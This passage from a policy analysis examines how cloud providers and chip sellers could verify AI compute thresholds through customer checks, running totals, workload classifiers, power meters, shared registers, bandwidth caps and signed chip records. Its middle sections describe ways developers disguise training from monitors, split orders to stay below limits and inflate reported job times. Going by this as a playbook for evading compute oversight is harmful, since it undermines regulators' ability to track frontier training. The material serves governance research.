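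New York will also have scientists to examine developers' claims. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced a state research centre with about 80 experts for this in November 2026. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It is therefore unlikely to tell a supplier about a model that nobody has announced.

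### Why the new company does not appear

Suppose the new company signs our order in December 2026, rents more chips elsewhere and in January begins training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations. That month it becomes a frontier developer under the California and New York definitions. But it had no revenue in 2026, so it is not a *large* frontier developer and does not have to register in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms that the registration duty applies only to large developers.

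If the company releases the model in September 2027, it has to publish a transparency report by then. If it earns $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must register in New York, more than a year after the provider sold it the chips. The EU's list could include the model earlier, but only if the company notified the Commission and the Commission was willing to name an unreleased model.

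A search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a customer will stay below a threshold. Companies on their first large run have no earlier model to report, and investors' money does not count as revenue. Providers most need outside information about these customers.

The established laboratory is easy to find, although its order may still be for running its chatbot. The provider can also learn from the search that the laboratory already has a very large model. A few hundred chips may be enough to fine-tune that model, so the provider should not clear even the laboratory's small orders on size alone.

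### A licence number at purchase

A regulator could solve the newcomer problem by making developers apply for a licence before they buy compute. The developer would give the regulator its forecast and receive a licence number. At the sale, the provider would look up the number and see the holder's name, the amount of compute the licence covered and its expiry date. The provider would not need to see the model's design or judge the forecast.

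Egan and Heim suggest that KYC could enforce other rules, though they do not describe a licence in this form. If safety standards for developers became mandatory, a provider could confirm that a customer met them before giving it access to large amounts of compute. Egan and Heim also mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, to sell the most advanced American chips only to buyers that accept minimum standards.

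None of the four threshold laws provides for such a number. The nearest substitutes are a copy of a developer's notification to the European Commission or proof that the developer has registered in New York. The notification would show that the customer had told the Commission about a model, but not that the Commission had checked the figures. The New York registration would not cover a particular model.

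The difficult choice is who would need a licence. If only developers planning to cross a threshold had to apply, the new company could avoid it by saying that its chips were for inference. If every order above 14 million H100-hours needed a licence, the company would have to apply whatever it said, but so would a company running a large chatbot. The second rule is easier for a seller to follow, but it would turn the licence into a limit on capacity, with the same overreach as other capacity rules. The regulator could avoid this by offering a quick exemption for inference, but it would then have to decide whether to believe the applicants.

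Long leases would be a problem too, because the customer can't yet forecast its later runs. The regulator could license the company for a yearly amount of compute and let it report individual runs later. That would suit the established laboratory, although the provider would learn less about each purchase.

A customer could also show the same number to several providers. Suppose the licence covers 25 million H100-hours and the new company buys 21.6 million from each of two providers. Each sale is within the limit, but together they come to 43.2 million. To prevent this, every provider would have to report its sales, and the regulator would have to deduct each one from the licence as it happened.

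## What can sellers measure after the sale, alone and together?

A cloud provider with a 90-day contract supplies the chips hour by hour and can stop partway through. So the provider in our example can approve the first month based on what it knows, count what the customer uses, and decide again before the second month, at every renewal, and whenever the customer asks for more chips. By then the customer has done some of the computation that nobody could verify at signing.

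A chip seller can also do a little of this, for example by shipping 10,000 chips in four batches and asking for an updated training plan before each one. But the buyer can keep training for years with the chips it already has, so the seller's only leverage is the batches it hasn't shipped.

### A running total for the order

A contract could let the provider keep a running total of the customer's operations. The provider would warn the customer at half of a threshold, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, but would also ask for an updated forecast. At 90%, it would pause the chips until the customer shows that it has made the disclosures the law requires or that the chips are being used for something else. The pause can end then because training past a threshold is legal. None of the four threshold laws requires this arrangement, so it would have to be in the contract.

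The dates again depend on how the provider counts compute. The table compares measured use, at 40% of the 16-bit peak, with chip-hours converted at the 8-bit peak.

| Threshold and method of counting | Warning (50%) | Pause (90%) | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, measured use | Day 15 | Day 27 | Day 30 |
| 10^25, chip-hours at peak | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| 10^26, measured use | Day 147 | Day 264 | Day 293 |
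| 10^26, chip-hours at peak | Day 30 | Day 53 | Day 59 |

Our order ends on day 90 with a measured total of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which is too low to trigger the American warning. If the customer keeps renewing and the provider carries the total over each time, the warning comes in the second 90-day term and the pause comes six days before the end of the third.

If the provider could measure only chip-hours, it would pause the customer on day 53, when the chips had actually performed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the American threshold. If it could also measure utilisation and number format, it could let the customer continue for another seven months.

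Adding chips also makes the dates earlier. If the customer goes from 10,000 chips to 30,000 on day 60, the measured American warning comes on day 89 instead of day 147, and the pause on day 128 instead of day 264. An expansion is therefore a good time to ask for a new forecast.

The total also has to include any compute already used to train the model. If the customer arrives with a model that has already used 4 × 10^25 operations, the warning should come on day 30. Unless the provider supplied the earlier chips, it has to rely on the customer to report that figure.

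### Counting from bills and from meters

Heim and colleagues call this kind of counting "compute accounting" and describe two versions. The theoretical version applies the chip-based formula to billing data, with an assumed utilisation rate. Providers record usage time by the second or hour for on-demand chips, and by the day or month for reserved ones. Heim and colleagues think customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter.

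The empirical version uses hardware measurements. Chips have internal counters that record how many instructions they execute. The provider can also measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory, how much data the machines send each other and how much power they draw. Power is the roughest guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, and an engineer would need to calibrate it for each type of chip.

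Avellar and Grunewald propose audits based on this method. A provider would calculate each customer's operations from allocation logs, check the result against the chip-hours it billed, and report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The audits would cover only customers in high-risk countries who exceed some number of chip-hours per quarter. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness "medium" and call the method "novel" because nobody yet uses it to check compliance with export controls.

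When a provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a default value. If the default were 40%, the compute estimate could be twice the true figure for a customer running at 20%, or two thirds of it for one running at 60%. That would be accurate enough to find customers far above a limit, but not to decide close cases.

Half-yearly reports are also too slow for the schedule above, since our 90-day rental could begin and end between two of them. The audits would be more useful for checking whether the provider had counted honestly. Avellar and Grunewald designed them for a possible American limit on the total compute that foreign providers may supply to some customers. But the limit BIS adopted in November 2026 is on capacity, so an auditor enforcing it would need to add up the chips' peak speeds rather than the operations they performed.

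### Telling training from inference

To find out how much of the running total is training, the provider has to work out what kind of job the chips are doing, which engineers call workload classification. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that many already collected signals useful for this as part of running their services.

| Signal | Do providers have it? | What it can reveal |
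|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, hours and network ordered | Yes, for billing | The most computation possible, and whether the chips can work as one cluster |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | Yes, and some bill for it | Whether the chips are serving outside users or working with another site |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Regular cycles of computing and communicating, which are typical of training |
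| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Steady heavy use, and a better count of operations |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | The answer itself, along with the customer's trade secrets |

Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, the machines would communicate in set patterns, and little data would pass between the cluster and the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, receives questions and sends back replies, and its load changes as people wake up and go to bed.

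The number format a chip uses is a poor signal of whether it is doing training or inference. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), consider it too unreliable because developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although some people expect training to need more bits per number than inference. They think it may be more promising to monitor the model's parameters in memory, since training changes them repeatedly and inference doesn't. They estimate that this method would take up to three years to develop.

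Heim and colleagues suggest combining the signals with the customer's statement. The provider would record examples of training and inference on each large cluster type it rents out, use them to build a classifier (software that sorts jobs into types), and compare its result with the type of job the customer declared. The provider would investigate further when the two differed or the classification was uncertain. This is more realistic than relying on software alone, because the customer can often explain an odd reading in one phone call.

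Reinforcement learning would be hard for any such system to measure, because long stretches of it look like inference. A classifier could label every minute correctly and still leave most of the job out of the training total, because it would count those stretches as inference.

### What experiments have found

In 2024, Heim and colleagues had to rely on studies of ordinary research computing. In one, classifiers built from the records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. A threshold instead requires distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues also noted that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if errors meant reporting innocent customers to a regulator.

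In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and memory use, can distinguish training from other work. They ran 162 different jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, recording nine such readings once a second. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying training in runs it had not seen before. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else.

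The classifier judged periods of 30 seconds, and a day contains 2,880 of them. With a 3% false-alarm rate, a single chatbot would set off nearly 90 false alarms a day, so a provider would have to combine many readings before contacting a customer. Combining readings would help if the errors were random, but not if the classifier kept making the same mistake about the same chatbot.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work in 20 ways over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. When they tested it on a type of disguise it had never seen, it was right 92.2% of the time on average. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. In the hardest cases, where the person disguising the job had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught only 43% to 87%.

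The result for several chips is encouraging, because a large run has to use many chips that communicate with each other. But no machine in the experiment had more than eight chips, and our customer would have 10,000.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that there is a physical limit to how well training can be disguised as inference, because training takes about three times as much energy per token. The provider can use this directly only if it knows how many tokens the chips have processed, which it normally doesn't. A chatbot that processes three times as many tokens as a training run uses about as much energy, so energy use alone doesn't distinguish the two.

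The classifier also depends on readings that nobody has falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only the software it runs and not the machine underneath. If so, the cloud provider is fairly well placed to get such readings. A developer with its own data centre could report false readings unless something in the hardware prevented it.

An outside meter avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a later relative of the H100. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it hadn't seen before. They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three.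 It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth.

A special rule raised the figure for the fourth disguise to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the lower range is a better guide to how the system would handle a disguise they hadn't anticipated. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Putting a probe on each of 10,000 chips would be impractical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using one power meter for the whole building instead. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results in a cycle that repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false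 alarm rate.

The best disguise tested hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

If that penalty applied to our 300-billion-parameter model, training would take between 152 and 290 days instead of 79. The experiments were small, so nobody knows whether it would. But the extra operations would count towards the provider's running total, so a customer that hid its training from the power meter would use more chip-hours and reach the warning earlier in its project.

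Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of their power data and assigned 90% of the building's compute to one job. Our customer might have 10,000 chips in a hall of 60,000, where other customers' jobs could mask its power cycle unless the provider metered it separately. Other work with a similar cycle can also trigger a detection, because the method detects the cycle rather than the training itself.

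*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino et al., 2026) summarises a study of real cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare, against 21% for inference, because chips in training reach their peaks together. This confirms that the two differ on average, but the study didn't test whether anyone could classify an individual customer's job from its power use.

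None of these experiments included a real training run on thousands of chips or a paying customer who was trying to hide one. The researchers wrote all the disguised jobs themselves. A provider could reasonably use these methods today to decide which customers to question, but it would be unwise to cut off a customer based on a classifier alone.

### When each seller sees only part of a project

A provider's running total can be accurate but miss compute that the customer rents elsewhere. Suppose our customer rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider supplies 7.7 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold, but the whole project uses 3.1 × 10^25, which is over it. The customer may have a good reason to split the order, such as no single provider having 10,000 chips free, or it may be trying to stay below the limit at each provider.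 Researchers call splitting purchases to stay below a limit "structuring", after the similar practice in banking.

Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate at which a customer computes as well as the total, because the total restarts from zero at each new provider while the rate is visible on the first day. The regulator has to choose the rate limit carefully. A customer that wants to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days needs about 1.3 × 10^18 per second. Each of our four providers supplies about 1.0 × 10^18, so a limit of 1.3 × 10^18 wouldn't flag the customer at any of them.

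*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) suggests a much lower limit. Hidden training would still be possible, but too slow to be useful. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, so they would set the limit low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three or four years. For the EU threshold, a three-year minimum works out at about 1.1 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 270 H100s at 40% utilisation. Under this limit, each of our four providers would notice the customer immediately.

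Their method has two steps. First, each provider checks a job's total operations, its rate and the speed of the connections between machines. If all three are high, or if the customer has declared that it is training, the provider labels the job "training". If only one or two are high, it labels the job "potentially training". Second, someone collects each customer's labelled jobs from all providers and adds together those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, a regulator looks more closely.

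The method doesn't need a very accurate classifier. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires, so disguising a large job doesn't make it smaller. This argument holds for chip-hours as well as for measured operations. But running a large chatbot also takes a lot of computation, so the provider would label it "potentially training" every time.

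Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated data. Their case rests on several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can run the most advanced training jobs.
- Providers can record the necessary measurements and reliably identify their customers.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. It may be true of providers that can train a very large model alone, but a customer that splits a project can use smaller providers. Any company with a few hundred H100s could supply part of the compute in our example. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, which is true in principle, but the total omits the chips of every provider left out of the system.

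Sellers would also have to check many more customers than Seferis and Fist suggest. To enforce a 10^26 threshold, they would start looking at jobs of 10^24 operations. The start-up in our earlier example, with 1,000 H100s for 30 days, reaches 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation for about $1.3 million. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms partly because so few companies can pay for the largest training runs, but many more can spend $1.3 million.

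They admit that the method would fail in one case, if developers learned to train parts of a large model separately with almost no data passing between them. Nothing in the network traffic would then show that the parts belong to the same model. Researchers have already trained small models across separate sites with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist doubt that this works yet for the largest models, and expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to notice.

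The method also groups jobs by customer, so it depends on the identity checks from the previous section and would fail if undetected shell companies placed the four orders. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that a provider's customers could all be working for one organisation. That assumption is sensible for verifying a treaty between hostile states, but a cloud provider can't treat all its customers as a single suspect.

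### A shared register of large customers

In our example, the information that would reveal the project is spread across four companies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a platform where cloud providers would share this information. They compare the platform to a voluntary program under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets banks tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing and protects them from being sued for doing so.

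Something similar would let a provider that already had doubts about a customer ask whether the company had rented chips elsewhere. But each of our four providers sees an ordinary customer with 2,500 chips and has no reason to ask. The banks' $10,000 reports are a closer model, because banks file them whether or not they suspect anything.

A register on that model would need only a few facts about each large rental: a customer number that was the same at every provider, the type and number of chips, the dates and the chip-hours. The regulator could then add up four entries of 2,500 chips for the same customer and get 10,000. The register would not record what the chips were doing, so the regulator would still have to ask the customer or rely on the providers' classifications.

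The companies that would share this information are often competitors. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI companies either run large clouds or have close partnerships with companies that do, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. If every provider could read the register, Google could find out how much compute OpenAI had rented from a smaller company, and when. Providers could also see which customers were short of chips and charge them more.

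Heim and colleagues expect oversight to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only the largest providers and only customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is plausible if the register starts near 10^26 operations, but much less so if it starts at 10^24, which seems necessary for detecting split purchases.

Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with code numbers. This would protect a start-up among hundreds of similar ones, but so few companies rent 50,000 chips at a time that people in the industry could probably guess who they were. It would be better for providers to report to a central body that told them nothing unless a customer's combined total was too high. Even then, each provider would learn from the alert that its customer was using other suppliers, and a leak from the central body would expose the plans of every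 large developer.

Customers could also move to providers outside the system. Seferis and Fist consider this political problem harder than the technical one, because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to join it.

### Computing power that the developer owns

A complete register of cloud rentals would still leave out the chips developers own. For example, no cloud provider had a running total for xAI's H100s in Memphis. A developer with a site like that could do nine tenths of a training run on its own chips and rent the 10,000 chips in our example for the rest.

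Heim and colleagues would count a company that supplies its own computing as a compute provider, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. That would close the legal gap, but the company would be keeping the running total of its own use. Outside power meters would be more useful in this case than in a rented cluster, because the developer controls every other reading.

The United Nations briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how a developer divides it between training and inference, among the things that people could verify now or soon. In November 2026, two publications proposed a way to do this. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that AI companies should regularly report what they use their compute for and have independent auditors check the reports. His main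 aim is to make a verifiable slowdown of AI development possible. He thinks this would require auditors to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no other chips.

Under the procedure described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type and details such as who ran it and which code or data it used. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into categories that include serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and other research. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category. An outside auditor would verify the report.

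The published percentages wouldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company could report that 64% of its compute went to research on more capable models, as in one of Dean and Larsen's examples, whether it was training one large model or fifty small ones. An auditor could learn more from the logs behind the report, by finding the jobs that contributed to a particular model and adding up their operations.

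Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that even then, auditors using their proposed system with further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, it would be impressive as accounting but too imprecise for checking a threshold. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The company could therefore train a model above the American threshold using only compute within the margin of error.

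Cloud providers could help with Lifland's second check, which is for chips the auditors can't see. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the main weaknesses of their scheme and would have the company state that it isn't using any for this purpose. An auditor could compare that statement with bills from the company's cloud providers. If the company had left our 10,000 chips out of its log, the auditor would find them only by asking the right provider or searching a register that included the order.

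## Can hardware limit or prove what the chips are used for?

Even if an auditor finds a missing bill, the bill shows only that the company rented the chips. Researchers have proposed two ways for hardware to limit or prove what the chips are used for. A supplier could sell computing power in a form that can't support a large training run, or leave the chips unrestricted and keep records that prove afterwards what they ran. Much of this research concerns treaties between rival states, which might spend heavily on cheating. Checking a commercial customer is easier for a cloud provider, because the provider owns the machines.

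### Why training needs fast links

In a common arrangement for large runs, engineers divide the chips into groups and give each group a full copy of the model. Each training step then works like this:

1. Each group processes its own batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. These changes are called gradients, and there is one for each parameter.
2. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
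3. Every group applies the average, so that the copies stay identical, and starts on the next batch.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart calculate how much bandwidth a group of 128 H100s needs to train or run Llama 3.1 405B. In training, each group has to send and receive gradients for 405 billion parameters at every step, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A training step takes about 6.2 seconds, so the group needs about 131 gigabytes per second. A group that only answers questions exchanges text, which needs about 85 kilobytes per second, or 1.5 million times less.

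A seller could use this gap by capping the links between groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megabit per second as an example, which is enough for text. At that speed, one exchange of gradients would take about 75 days. Loading the model would take just as long, so they would occasionally allow full speed, for example once every 48 hours, through a switch that inspectors can see. A treaty would also need cameras, and perhaps metal cages to block hidden radio links.

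Engineers can also split a model by layers, with each group computing one part and passing its results to the next. This needs less communication, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that training under the cap would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's was, even if the developer compressed the data a hundredfold.

Such a cap would split our order into about 78 groups. In 90 days, a group of 128 H100s can perform at most 2 × 10^24 operations, even at its 8-bit peak, so no group could take a new model past the EU threshold. With the cap, a seller could therefore use the chip-hours calculation to clear a large order, not just small ones. As before, the calculation doesn't cover models that are already close to a threshold.

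### Training over slow links

The cap has to stop even a developer that has adapted its training methods to slow links. The groups can train separately for many steps between exchanges and compress what they send. In one experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, a small model trained about as well as usual with exchanges only every 500 steps, while a larger model, with 1.1 billion parameters, did slightly worse with exchanges every 125 steps. In another experiment, researchers compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without harming the result.

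Scher and Thiergart estimate that a developer could reduce communication by a factor of 10,000 by combining two separate 100-fold savings. A Llama-sized run would then need about 105 megabits per second for each group, an ordinary home broadband speed. Their cap is much lower than that, so it would still make the run about 100 times slower. They describe these figures as illustrative, partly because the two savings may not fully multiply.

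*ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a more recent and much larger example, Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that about 20 participants trained together with eight B200 chips each. They coordinated over a blockchain and exchanged heavily compressed updates. Their combined chips were about as fast as 364 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a ninth of the EU threshold. Import AI compares the model to a good one from 2023 or 2024.

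Covenant-72B makes a fixed cap look risky for a long lease, although it doesn't show that anyone could train a 10^26 model this way. Another hundredfold reduction in communication would remove the whole margin in Scher and Thiergart's example. The full-speed periods are probably a smaller problem. If the groups could exchange gradients only once every 48 hours, they would take about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the experiment.

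Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are harder to exclude, because chips that generate trial answers or training text mostly send out text, which the cap allows. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their method would be less useful if producing synthetic data came to make up most of the cost of training. A seller could therefore claim that the groups of chips did not jointly update one large model, but could not claim that the chips took no part in a large training run.

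### Permission that expires

Sellers could also supply chips that stop working unless someone renews the permission to use them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which can read everything that goes in or out. This processor could block the chip if, for example, the owner failed to install an update every three months or a licence had expired.

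This would give a chip seller some of the control that a cloud provider already has. At the 8-bit peak, our 10,000 chips need 59 days to reach 10^26 operations. If the seller issued a 58-day permission, the chips couldn't reach the threshold by themselves before it expired, and the seller could ask for a new forecast before renewing it. But a company running a chatbot would have to renew too, because the permission would limit how long the chips could run regardless of what they were used for.

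Petrie and colleagues also describe a narrower licence that customers would need only for computations above a threshold. The guarantee processors would then have to work together to add up the operations that went into each model, which is much harder than checking a date.

Whoever issues the permissions could shut down a customer's business, and a foreign buyer might reasonably fear that a government would use this power in an unrelated dispute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect the buyer but make it harder to stop a real violation quickly.

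### Records that the chips sign

To prove what a chip did, its owner needs records that nobody could have altered. In a process called attestation, a chip can sign a statement with a private key, a secret number stored on the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the statement came from that chip and hasn't changed since.

Attestation proves different things depending on what the chip signs. Current products can show that a chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware, its built-in control software, but not which model the customer trained. Baker and colleagues describe a stronger version in which chips would also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could let a developer combine records from many chips to prove that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without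 revealing the exact number.

Anyone who extracts the private key can sign anything, which makes the records worthless. The proposed enclosure would therefore erase the key if it detected tampering. The verifier would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip.

An alternative is to record the data outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute a "hash" of everything that passes, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash.

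### Re-running part of a job

Hashes prove that a developer hasn't changed its records since it made them, but the records could have been false from the start. A verifier could check them by repeating some of the work. The developer would save its code, data and regular snapshots of the model, and hand over their hashes as the job ran. Afterwards the verifier would choose a few short stretches of the job at random, re-run them from the snapshots and compare the results.

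Checking the records by re-running a random sample could take very little computing. In our order, 78 groups running for 90 days produce about 168,000 group-hours. If 5% of the records are false, a random sample of 100 group-hours has a 99.4% chance of including at least one false record. Re-running that sample would take 12,800 chip-hours, or 0.06% of the order, and cost about $23,000 at our assumed price. The verifier would also need the data each group received from the others during those hours, which would be an enormous amount to store for a large training run.

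The developer won't want to give its code and model to a verifier, and the verifier won't want to use chips that the developer controls. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side supply chips it trusts, re-run the same sample on them and compare the results under controlled conditions, in a facility with no outside network connection.

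Re-runs also have technical problems. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might design code or data to pass a partial re-run. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

### Leaving too few hours for a forbidden run

Re-running also makes it possible to prove that a customer did not carry out a run above the threshold. A chip fully occupied with one job can't work on another at the same time, so if the customer can account for enough of its chip-hours, too few remain for such a run.

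Our order has 21.6 million chip-hours, and 1.4 million of them are enough to reach 10^25 operations at the 8-bit peak. The customer would therefore have to account for about 94% of its chip-hours to prove that it hadn't trained a new model past the EU threshold. For 10^26, it would have to account for only about 35%. The proof gets harder for larger companies. A company with a million H100s would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours over the same 90 days to rule out a 10^26 run.

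A customer could cheat by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. If it reports 100 hours for a job that efficient code finishes in 60, it has 40 hours left for undeclared work. Re-running a sample of the jobs would reveal some of this cheating, and power meters could help, but Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem. The proof also covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

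| Mechanism | What it can show | What an outsider must trust | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups | The groups did not jointly update one large model | The network equipment and whoever inspects it | Less flexible chips, slow loading of models | A provider can do a basic version; a version for treaties needs special equipment |
| Expiring permission | The chips did not run for longer than allowed | The issuer and the enclosure | New hardware, risk of wrongful shutdown | A proposal for chip sales; routine for cloud access |
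| Signed chip records | Now: genuine chip and firmware. Later: what it ran | The chip's makers and the secrecy of its key | Older chips may need replacing | Firmware checks are on sale; records of jobs are still research |
| Partial re-running | The sampled records are accurate | The chips that repeat the work | Storage and a secure facility | Research designs |
| Accounting for chip-hours | Too little computing was left for a forbidden run | The checks on each job and the count of chips | Evidence for most of the customer's work | Research designs |

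In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that people could get around the hardware methods until research made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance much sooner, although these depend on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Researchers are still working on basic designs for the hardware methods. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, covered confidential computing, re-running and sensors, among other methods.

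### What Nvidia sells, and what it now requires

The closest product on the market is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service for data-centre chips. The chips' operator installs a small program on its servers that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia, these include power, temperature, utilisation and the health of the connections. The service can also run daily attestation checks on firmware and configuration, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two generations after the H100.

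The signed checks cover a chip's integrity, but Nvidia doesn't describe the utilisation readings as signed. The service also can't disable chips remotely. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia deliberately left out this ability to avoid concerns about a "kill switch".

Nvidia introduced the service as optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software is meant to verify chips' identity and location for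 BIS audits. The service covers more than 100,000 chips so far. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not announced any penalty for refusing.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Timing a chip's reply to a signal can help prove where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness "high", though it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

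Physical inspections can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server builder Supermicro, who allegedly sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during an inspection. The replicas would have failed a check that required the chips to sign a reply.

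The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, so the act might not require any change to the chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and predictable inspections would give a smuggler time to prepare.

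The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require tracking software makes the association's objection less convincing, at least for location tracking.

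The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

Location checks would not show a seller what a chip is doing. A chip in Frankfurt reports the same location whether it is training a model above 10^26 operations or ranking products for an online shop, and its user may be in another country. Location checks still matter for compute thresholds because a verifier can't add up chip-hours without knowing how many chips there are. They also help enforce the remote-access rule.

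### What the provider could offer our customer

If a customer says its 10,000 chips are for a chatbot, the provider could offer them in 78 groups of about 128, with capped links between groups. Because the provider owns the network, it could set the cap and watch for changes without cameras or special switches. In return, it could ask fewer questions and exempt the customer from the checks for large training runs. An honest chatbot company might accept this if its model runs well on 128 chips. Another might refuse because it wants to train on spare chips at night, which the provider would also want to know.

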